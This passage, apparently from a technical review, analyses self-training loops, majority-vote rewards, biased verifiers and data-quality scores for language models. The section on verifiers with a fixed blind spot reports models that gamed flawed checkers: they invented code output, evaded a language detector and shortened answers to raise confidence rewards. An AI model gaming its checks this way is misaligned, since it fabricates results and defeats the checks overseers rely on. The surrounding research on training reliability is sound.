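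I(X; Zₜ, Zₜ₊₁) = I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) = I(X; Zₜ₊₁) + I(X; Zₜ | Zₜ₊₁)

The vertical bar means "given". I(X; Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) is zero, because the new model tells us nothing about X that the old one didn't. The last term cannot be negative, so

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

This is the data processing inequality. Now suppose that a signal S from an external standard also affects training. The limit becomes

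I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The extra term is the information about X that S provides beyond what the model already contains. For the clinic question, a calendar can supply this information, but repeated checks by a copy of the generator cannot.

Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts. The judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a short reply, and decide whether a response complied. The responses it judged stayed the same, but its acceptance rate fell every round until it rejected nearly everything. Its criticisms looked plausible in each round, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the drift. The inequality explains why nothing inside this closed loop could correct the judge, but it doesn't predict whether the judge would become too strict or too lenient.

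The inequality limits information, but a model can get better at answering questions without gaining information. Sharpening can make it more likely to produce right answers to which it already assigns high probability, and the model may also use information it already has about one problem to solve another. Real loops are also rarely completely closed, since people often write the questions, and the choice of questions can carry information.

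### Training on majority votes

Training on majority votes shows how much a model can improve without outside labels. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label, here the winner of the vote, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects earlier results for this method. In six settings where the models did not train on the test questions, voted labels produced 55% to 100% of the improvement that true labels did. In another experiment, a Qwen model trained on the 500 mathematics problems used to test it, and the accuracy of its majority answers rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, its single answers were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been before.

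Training on other self-derived rewards has come close to matching training on true labels. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, rewarded answers that the intermediate reasoning steps consistently pointed to. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 51.8% for the same model trained on true labels. They also point out that a model rewarded by majority vote could earn full marks by answering "0" to every problem.

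Voted labels work surprisingly well in training, given how often they are wrong on hard questions. Wilson and colleagues explain this by how questions in a batch affect one another. A model updates the same parameters for every question in a batch, so its answer to one question changes mostly because of the others. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, they found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They also examined 76 questions with wrong votes from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. By a first-order estimate, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

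### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare voted labels with true ones, Wilson and colleagues calculate the update that each would produce from the same answers. For question i, with sampled answers yᵢⱼ and rewards rᵢⱼ,

gᵢ(r) = Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − r̄ᵢ) ∇_θ log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

Here r̄ᵢ is the average reward for the question, and the gradient ∇_θ log p(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer yᵢⱼ more likely. Adding gᵢ over all the questions in a batch gives the batch update. Let G_true be this update with true labels and G_vote the update with voted labels. Then

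G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number β is the shrinkage, the share of the true-label update that voting fails to deliver. If β is between 0 and 1, the model moves in the right direction but more slowly. The misdirection is R = ‖E‖ / ‖G_true‖, or how far the update moves sideways relative to the length of the true-label update.

Random errors in the labels cause shrinkage but, on average, no misdirection. Suppose someone flips each true reward, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability ε. The expected reward is then

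(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε

Subtracting the average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε)G_true. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the model still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the original speed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows more generally that if a verifier accepts wrong answers at one fixed rate and rejects right ones at another, the update is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

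Majority votes do not make errors by random flipping, so their effect depends on error coherence, the degree to which errors on different questions push in the same direction. If B vectors have typical length s and average alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is Bs²(1 + (B − 1)ρ). When ρ is zero, the sum grows only as the square root of B, as in a random walk. When ρ is positive, it eventually grows in proportion to B. Applying this to both the errors and the true-label gradients gives

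R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

In this formula:

- ε is the share of questions with a wrong voted label, and B is the number of questions in the batch.
- s_e is the typical length of the sideways error on such a question, and s_g is the typical length of a true-label gradient.
- ρ_e is the error coherence, and ρ_g is the coherence of the true-label gradients.

If ρ_e is zero and ρ_g is positive, misdirection tends to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If both are positive, it tends to a floor:

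R → ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

Suppose 20% of the voted labels are wrong, the two kinds of gradient have equal length, and the coherence of the true-label gradients is 0.02. The misdirection is then as follows:

| Questions in the batch | Error coherence 0 | Error coherence 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 2,048 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Ever larger | tends to 0 | tends to 0.30 |

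Coherent and incoherent errors do similar harm in a small batch, but in a large one the incoherent errors nearly cancel out, while the effect of coherent errors remains. In a batch of 256, incoherent errors in 40% of the labels would cause a misdirection of 0.26, less than the 0.33 caused by coherent errors in only 20%. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage that wrong labels do.

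The formula covers only the part of an error that is perpendicular to the true-label update. Coherent errors can also point directly against that update, which makes β larger. If β exceeds 1, training moves the model away from the correct behaviour.

### Measured error coherence

Wilson and colleagues measured these updates on five Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Even two true-label updates from different questions pointed in noticeably different directions, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84. They therefore split the questions into halves and corrected for this sampling noise:

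c = X / √(YZ)

X is the cosine between the voted update on one half and the true-label update on the other. Y is the cosine between the two true-label updates, and Z is the cosine between the two voted ones. The result estimates how well the updates would agree in a very large batch. It was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models, and every 95% confidence interval included 1. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

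The majority vote's errors also had almost no alignment. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment of true-label gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the errors, the figures were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as with a purely random reward.

To separate the effect of error rate from that of coherence, the researchers altered true labels in two ways. They either flipped them at random or flipped about the same number by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosines with the true-label update were:

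| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the expected direction of the update, as the theory predicts. When the rule flipped 30% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The rule's errors had an average alignment of 0.042 to 0.048, compared with 0.0079 for the true-label gradients on this model.

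Rewards that favour one kind of answer on every question also fell short, though often by less. An off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.98, even though the alignment of its errors was 0.054, higher than for the length rule. So the damage depends on the size of the errors, as the formula shows, and on their direction relative to the true-label update, as well as on their coherence.

The main comparison leaves out questions on which a model's 16 answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update on them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 questions. Putting them back raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine was still 0.985, with a confidence interval that included 1. Many of a model's most confident mistakes are on questions that this rule excludes. In the clinic example, the generator gives the right answer with probability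 0.05, so all 16 answers would be wrong 44% of the time.

Whether errors cancel also depends on the choice of questions. The models trained on varied mathematics problems, where one wrong majority answer probably has little to do with the next. In a synthetic set of day counts that all contain the same mistake, the errors should be highly coherent, and adding more questions of the same kind will not average them out. Wilson and colleagues expect voted labels to fail where a misconception affects many questions.

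Voting may also help less when a dataset is labelled once and used for a long time. At step 20 of training, the researchers relabelled the current model's answers with the original model's majority votes. These old votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the update that true labels would have produced, while fresh votes produced 98%.

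Training on true labels still gave better results than training on voted labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on 500 mathematics problems had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels, but only to 77.2% with voted ones. The gap was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points with true labels and 23.7 with voted ones. Voting therefore mostly made the model better at producing, in a single attempt, answers that it could already reach by majority.

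Small errors accumulate, so the two runs can drift apart even when their updates agree at each step. The vote's errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.400 for the true-label gradients and 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine steps measured, the accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk. The full training runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single model, so they provide little evidence about what happens over hundreds of steps.

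### From early gains to collapse

Accuracy often falls in longer runs. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes and four rewards based on the model's confidence. At first, voting matched or beat true labels on three benchmarks. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Nearly all of the many training settings the researchers tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

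Their explanation is that if a question's majority answer stays the same and every round makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. In an idealised version of the process, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed number. If that number is 2 for the clinic question, the odds of "7" start at 9 to 1 and reach 72 to 1 after three rounds, while the probability of "8" falls from 5% to about 0.7%.

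A common training method makes it even harder for a correct minority answer to persist. The method divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 15 of 16 answers are "7" and one is "8", each "7" receives a weight of +0.26, and the "8" receives −3.87. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that as agreement approaches 100%, the weight on the majority answers tends to zero and the penalty on minority answers grows without limit. Once all 16 answers agree, that question produces no update, so voting can no longer correct the shared answer if it is wrong.

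Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through this process in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across the models and benchmarks they analysed, 21.6% of problems were initially solvable but lost accuracy during training, while the model learned to solve only 0.7% that it could not solve before. The damage was concentrated in weaker models. On one benchmark, 53.8% of problems got worse for a small Llama model, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. These losses were not visible in the Llama model's overall accuracy on that benchmark, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

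The correct answer often won the vote early in training on problems that the model later got wrong. For the Llama model, it won about 58% of early votes on such problems and almost none by the final third of training. The voted label changed often at first, then settled before the fall in accuracy showed. A developer can track these changes without true labels, but a settled vote may also mean that the model has reached the right answer.

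The single-question account doesn't explain everything. He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of six problems where the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed. In another experiment, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was correct, yet the model had improved on two benchmarks. This fits the idea that a wrong label has little effect on other questions unless many labels share the same error. But Qwen models can improve from rewards unrelated to correctness, so these gains are weak evidence that the votes themselves taught the model anything.

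The model's overall performance was also more stable when it trained on few problems, although wrong answers to those problems could still become permanent. Over 600 steps, performance collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The researchers suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour much. The model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the one trained on 32.

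They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true labels. In fast runs, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate. Measuring that accuracy requires true answers, although they describe the test as requiring no true labels.

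Rewards for confidence can fail more uniformly than votes. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four such rewards to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write programs. The best reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, higher than the 15.4% reached by step 100 when training on real test results. All four then levelled off or declined, and one fell to 9.3% by step 200. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, because shorter responses earned higher confidence scores. With real test results as the reward, responses stayed at around 5,300 tokens. Shorter responses earned a higher confidence reward on almost every problem, so the effect built up across the batch, much as the length rule's errors did.

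*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that voting also produces a shared habit, because majority rewards and shared parameters inevitably drive a model towards giving every question the same answer, such as "0". Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction in the vote's errors, but their result covers only a short period. Both can be right if a small shared error takes many steps to dominate.

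### When a verifier has a fixed blind spot

Self-derived labels are hard to study because their errors change as the model changes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding known errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. Without the added errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers because of their format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed progress. One model switched to Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

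Accepting wrong answers that shared some feature was more harmful. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to use the word but mostly kept reasoning correctly, and its accuracy stopped rising at a lower level. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code, pretend to run it and invent the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The difference depended on whether responses containing the accepted word were typically better or worse than average, and on how common they were at the start.

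The most relevant test for day counts used nearly correct answers. Training plateaued when the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Results were worse when it accepted errors in only one direction, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. A checker that accepted day counts one too low but rejected those one too high could have the same effect.

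Using the exact checker for one step in ten overcame most of the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required exact checks in half of the steps. The amount of outside checking a model needs therefore depends on what the unreliable checker rewards the rest of the time. These experiments used one simple kind of arithmetic and errors chosen by the researchers, so the proportions may not apply to other tasks.

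### Filtering with a biased verifier

Developers who use synthetic data often filter it and retrain the model on what remains, instead of using reinforcement learning. Without a filter, whether errors build up depends partly on whether developers keep the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that errors grow without limit if each round's synthetic data replace the previous data, but stay within a limit if the data accumulate. Keeping errors within a limit doesn't by itself improve the model.

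A verifier can produce improvement, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* describes where it eventually leads. The analysis uses linear regression, with true parameters θ* and a verifier whose own best estimate of them is θ_c. The verifier accepts a synthetic example with input x and output y if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here r controls how strict the verifier is, and σ_c accounts for noise in the output. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

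Even a biased verifier can help in the short run, because removing examples that disagree with it reduces the random errors of a model trained on limited real data. But this filtering also pulls the model towards θ_c. One round of retraining improves the model if enough examples pass the filter and the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias.

In the long run, the pull towards the verifier wins. Under the conditions of the theorem, after k rounds,

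E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where θₖ is the model's estimate after round k and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing without limit, the noise disappears and the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes this happen faster, but the model still ends up in the same place.

Suppose the true value of some parameter is 1.0, the model's first estimate is 1.4, and the verifier's is 0.7. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, and we ignore noise, the model changes like this:

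| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Eventually | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A developer who tested only the first round would see a large improvement. Further rounds would undo most of it, but the final estimate would still be better than the first. Only an unbiased verifier leads to the true value, and if the verifier's estimate were 0.5, the model would end up worse than it started.

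Experiments with images of handwritten digits support this pattern. The researchers trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the synthetic images that a verifier judged most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's best score was 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better). A generator trained directly on those 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined, and retraining without a verifier made the images much worse.

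The improvement came from the verifier, which had seen many more real images than the generator. However, *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that if a verifier has seen only scarce or local data, the examples it selects will reflect that data instead of the full range of cases.

Even an exact verifier has limits, because it can only choose among the examples that the generator writes. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier that knows the true answer and accepts a synthetic one if its error is at most δ. In their linear model, the error of a synthetic answer has two parts:

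error = (the model's systematic error on that input) + (random generation noise)

When random noise is low, an answer can pass a strict verifier only where the model's systematic error is small. The verifier then mostly keeps examples the model already handles well, and training on them corrects little. When noise is higher, it happens to offset the systematic error in some answers, and the verifier can select those. Too much noise makes the accepted data less useful again, so an intermediate amount works best.

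A strict check, with a threshold that is small compared with the noise, can remove most of the inherited error. If every round of retraining updates all the parameters, the initial error then shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. But a stricter check leaves fewer examples. When training updates only some of the parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, tightening the check beyond a certain point can make predictions worse.

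For the clinic question, a developer who checked answers against a calendar would reject every "seven" and accept every "eight". If the generator writes "eight" in one answer out of 20, the developer can sample many answers and train on the few correct ones. If it always writes "seven", every answer is rejected, and the filtered dataset contains no example from which the student could learn the right answer.

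## How well do the scores in use predict the results of training?

The most direct way to test a quality score is to apply it to several datasets, train a student on each, and see whether the datasets with better scores produced better students. This is a test of criterion validity, with training utility as the criterion. Each dataset needs its own training run, so most tests use few datasets. Jung and colleagues used 300 when they validated G-Vendi, but they drew all the datasets for a task from a single pool. A developer choosing between datasets from different sources has much less evidence to rely on.

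### Eighteen scores in six domains

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, compared 18 scores on datasets from different sources. For each of six domains, they collected between eight and 14 public training datasets, many of them model-written. They fine-tuned three base models on each dataset (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3) and tested the resulting students on benchmarks for the domain. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between scores and results:

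r = Σ(qᵢ − q̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(qᵢ − q̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here qᵢ is the score of dataset i, sᵢ is the student's benchmark result after training on it, and the bars mark averages. A correlation of 1 means results rise linearly with the score, and −1 means they fall linearly. Scores such as perplexity apply to single examples, so Liang and colleagues averaged them over each dataset.

Seventeen of the scores already existed. The other was their own Distributional Alignment Score, or DAS, which measures how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset for the domain. It uses embeddings of 5,000 examples from each and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

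MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

In this formula, x and x′ are random examples from the dataset, and y and y′ are random examples from the reference. The similarity k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the third measures similarity between the sets. If both sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. DAS is the negative of the MMD, so a higher score is better.

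The table below gives the size of the correlation for DAS and six other scores, averaged over the three base models and ignoring its direction:

| Score | General text | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Reward model, trained on preferences between answers | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
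| A model's rating of the expertise a text requires | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Superfiltering, a relative of IFD | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| *Number of datasets* | *14* | *10* | *9* | *8* | *8* | *8* |

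DAS had the highest or joint highest average in four domains, and it was the only score to exceed 0.70 in all three of mathematics, science and medicine. None of the 17 existing scores was reliable in every domain. Superfiltering, for example, did best in finance but was almost uninformative in mathematics and science. The reward model took about a third of the computing time of DAS and came fairly close to it on general text and mathematics, but it was weak in medicine.

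A large correlation is useful only if its direction is predictable, and Liang and colleagues found that some scores changed sign. In law, the correlations for Deita-Quality, a model-based rating, had absolute values of 0.46 for Qwen, 0.59 for Llama and 0.24 for Mistral, but their signed average was only 0.04. The correlation for Llama must therefore have had the opposite sign to the other two, so a rule that picked good legal data for Llama would have picked bad data for Qwen. By the same arithmetic, DAS changed sign between models in finance.

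Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons why DAS did badly in finance and law. The first is that each of these pools contained one dataset on the subject and seven on other subjects, which left few differences for the score to detect. But the medical pool had the same mix, and DAS did well there. The second is that the benchmarks test professional conventions that general-purpose embeddings may not represent. This seems more plausible, though Liang and colleagues did not test it with a specialised embedding model.

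### What a correlation from eight datasets can prove

Correlations from so few datasets are very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation with

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This quantity has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of datasets. For r = 0.70 and eight datasets, z is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.447. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.01 to 1.74, and converting these limits back gives correlations from −0.01 to 0.94. The same correlation would mean much more with a larger pool:

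| Number of datasets | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 14 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| 41 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

These intervals assume that the datasets are independent and that scores and results are roughly normally distributed. Pools that mix relevant and irrelevant datasets may fit the second assumption poorly.

Low correlations are just as uncertain. With eight datasets, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval from −0.60 to 0.79. If we treat each of DAS's averages as a single correlation from eight datasets, the difference between medicine (0.77) and finance (0.18) is not statistically significant. Averaging over three base models does not triple the evidence, because the models trained on the same eight datasets and one unusual dataset can affect all three results. The best evidence for DAS comes from mathematics, where the correlation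 for Mistral was 0.94 across ten datasets, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.99.

Comparing many scores also raises the chance that one will appear to predict the results by luck. If 18 scores were independent and unrelated to the results, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one reached statistical significance at the 5% level. Real scores overlap, which lowers this figure somewhat, but part of the top score's lead in a small pool is probably due to luck.

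A single dataset can also produce most of a correlation. Suppose a score has no relationship to the results among seven off-topic datasets, and the eighth, on-topic dataset lies d standard deviations above the average of the others on both the score and the benchmark. The overall correlation is then

r = d² / (d² + 8)

When d is 5, the correlation is 0.76. The score can only identify which dataset is about the right subject, though a developer might take this correlation as a sign that it can rank datasets. Liang and colleagues deliberately included off-topic datasets because the results might otherwise have been too similar to correlate with anything. For a developer choosing among several medical datasets, the correlation among those datasets matters more, and it cannot be calculated from a pool with only one medical dataset.

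### Gains and losses from synthetic data

The other half of *DataPrep-Bench* measures how much synthetic data helps. Liang and colleagues gave 12 generation methods the same source material, mostly textbooks. The methods were fixed workflows, single prompts to models such as GPT-5.2, or agents that worked through the material piece by piece. The researchers trained two base models on each resulting dataset together with Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and answers. For comparison, they trained each model on Dolly-15k alone.

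| Domain | Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly only | With synthetic data | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly only | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 77.7 | 75.9 to 78.2 | 67.1 | 47.4 to 52.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 17.8 to 25.5 | 11.7 | 5.8 to 11.0 |
| Science | 27.9 | 19.8 to 26.8 | 13.2 | 3.1 to 9.3 |
| Medicine | 36.3 | 29.1 to 43.8 | 20.4 | 29.9 to 36.1 |
| Finance | 57.8 | 41.9 to 64.8 | 15.1 | 27.4 to 36.5 |
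| Law | 74.5 | 56.5 to 77.2 | 69.5 | 69.8 to 76.4 |

Of the 144 combinations of method, domain and base model, synthetic data lowered the average benchmark result in 84, raised it in 58 and left it unchanged in two. The changes ranged from a loss of 19.7 points, for Llama on general text, to a gain of 21.4 points, for Llama in finance with data from a workflow called DataFlow-Skill. In science, every synthetic dataset made both models worse.

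Training on the same financial questions, written by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised Llama's result by 13.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 15.9. A score computed from the data alone could not have predicted both outcomes, because it would be the same for both student models.

Some of these changes may have little to do with knowledge. After training on Dolly-15k alone, Llama answered only 12.6% of multiple-choice accounting questions correctly, although guessing among four options would give 25%. Most of the synthetic datasets raised this to between 22% and 28%, so the student models may mainly have learned to answer in the expected form. On a four-option science test where Llama had scored 25.3%, it scored between 5.6% and 17.3% after training on synthetic science data. A model that had only forgotten the science should still score about 25% by guessing, so these models probably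 also stopped giving answers in a usable form.

The datasets also differed greatly in size, because Liang and colleagues let each method set the number of examples. One agent produced 249 finance examples, which raised Qwen's result from 57.8 to 59.3. Another produced 106,401, and the result fell to 55.5. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number.

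Liang and colleagues argue that superficial quality scores would have missed these losses. They may well be right, but they evaluated the 18 scores on the public datasets and did not report scores for the datasets in this experiment. Those scores would have been a useful further test, since the datasets came from the same books.

### Perplexity and familiar benchmarks

The largest study of perplexity as a predictor had more favourable results. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, usually with 1,000 examples from each. On many combinations of model and benchmark, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model produced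 larger gains. Average length was only modestly related to the gains, and similarity in meaning between training data and benchmark was a weaker predictor than perplexity.

The number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Each dataset has one average perplexity under each base model, so any one base model allows a comparison of only ten datasets. Testing many base models shows that the pattern recurs across models, but not that it would hold for other datasets. Three of the ten datasets were parts of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, and training on FLAN harmed performance on most benchmarks. If those three also had high perplexity, they could account for much of the relationship. NaturalQuestions, one of the few benchmarks on which FLAN helped, is also part of the FLAN training data.

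Harada and colleagues found that similarity to the benchmark mattered less than perplexity, while Liang and colleagues found in *DataPrep-Bench* that similarity to a reference dataset was the best predictor. Both results may be right for the datasets each group tested. Liang and colleagues judged each dataset on a single domain and included many off-topic datasets, which favors scores that measure topic. Harada and colleagues used a broad range of benchmarks, so general improvement at following instructions could matter more than topic. Their base models had not yet learned to follow instructions, and 1,000 examples were often enough to teach them. Using 20,000 did not consistently improve the results.

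In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested selection by perplexity over several rounds. A small Qwen model wrote 160 passages about financial risk, a selection rule kept half of them, and the model trained on those before writing the next 160. One rule kept the passages with the lowest perplexity under a separate, smaller Qwen model. Another kept those that a classifier was least able to attribute to a known model. After the first round, the model trained under the perplexity rule had lower perplexity on human-written text in all five pairs of runs.

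That advantage disappeared in later rounds. Over three rounds, perplexity on human text rose by an average of 7.54 points per round with the perplexity rule, 7.37 with the other rule and 7.39 with random selection. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rules was −0.79 to 1.27. Armstrong calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 points per round, so either rule could still be somewhat better. A test after one round of training can therefore favour a score that has no clear advantage after three.

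Low perplexity could always predict larger benchmark gains even if some low-perplexity items were false. Suppose a training set of 1,000 varied questions includes 50 day counts, and the base model, like the generator in the clinic example, miscounts days by subtracting the dates. The set has lower perplexity under that model if all 50 answers contain this error than if they are right. A student model learns to follow instructions about equally well from either version. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions contains two day counts, and the error does not spread to other topics, the two students' scores can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Low perplexity would correctly predict a large gain from the version with 50 false answers.

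Most benchmark questions cover subjects that many people have written about, where models are often accurate. Developers tend to use synthetic data where existing material is scarce, and models may make more errors there. A score's success in predicting results on benchmarks about familiar subjects is therefore weak evidence of how well it rates the items that most need checking. Given Yu and colleagues' results with wrong solutions, a benchmark gain is also not a reliable sign that the mathematics in the training data was right.

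### When a simpler property explains the prediction

A score may predict training results only because it is correlated with something simpler. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, looked for such effects in four scores:

- Response ratio is the number of tokens in the answer divided by the number in the prompt.
- Alignment is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the answer.
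- Semantic density measures how rare the words in the answer are.
- Length is the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer.

They sorted the examples by each score, divided them into three parts with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained a student on each part. They did this with two base models and two large collections of language tasks, Natural Instructions and FLAN, for a total of 48 training runs. They measured each student's perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate its answers to 100 of them.

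Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. The students trained on examples with the highest ratios generally had the lowest perplexity on held-out examples. The judge model also rated their answers relatively highly, though the confidence intervals overlapped heavily in the results the researchers treat as representative. High alignment also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the students trained on the middle third of alignment scores did best.

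The overlap between the scores suggests why. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios were also in the top third for alignment. On FLAN, 49.2% were in the middle third and 20.0% in the top third. In both collections, the alignment third that gave the best training results also had the most examples with high response ratios.

Necula and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the examples with the highest response ratios and dividing the rest by alignment again. With Qwen on FLAN, the middle third was no longer competitive with the top third. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and divided the rest by response ratio, the results hardly changed. This is good evidence that response ratio explained the unexpected success of the middle third. Response ratio did not explain everything, since the top third by semantic density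 contained 52.5% of the high-ratio examples in FLAN but did not produce the lowest perplexity.

Response ratio may itself be a proxy for the amount of text that the student learns to write. In FLAN, the median high-ratio example had 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 answer tokens, compared with 113.5 and 3 for the rest. Going by these medians, answers made up about 36% of the tokens in the high-ratio examples and less than 3% in the rest. The student learns mainly from predicting answers, so for the same total number of tokens, the high-ratio examples gave it roughly 14 times as much to learn from. Giving every student the same number of answer tokens would show whether high-ratio examples are also better in some other way.

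Measuring the outcome by perplexity on held-out data may add to the effect. If perplexity is averaged over all answer tokens, a few long answers count for more than many one-word answers, which favours students trained on long answers. The study used a single random seed and a tenth of the training data, and it covers only the early stage of instruction tuning.

Whatever explains its success, response ratio contains no information about whether an answer is true. "Seven" and "eight" have the same ratio as answers to the clinic question, and a worked solution that ends in "seven" has a higher ratio than a bare "eight". A developer who evaluates a more elaborate score should at least check whether it predicts results better than response ratio does.

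### Ranking datasets with unlabelled real examples

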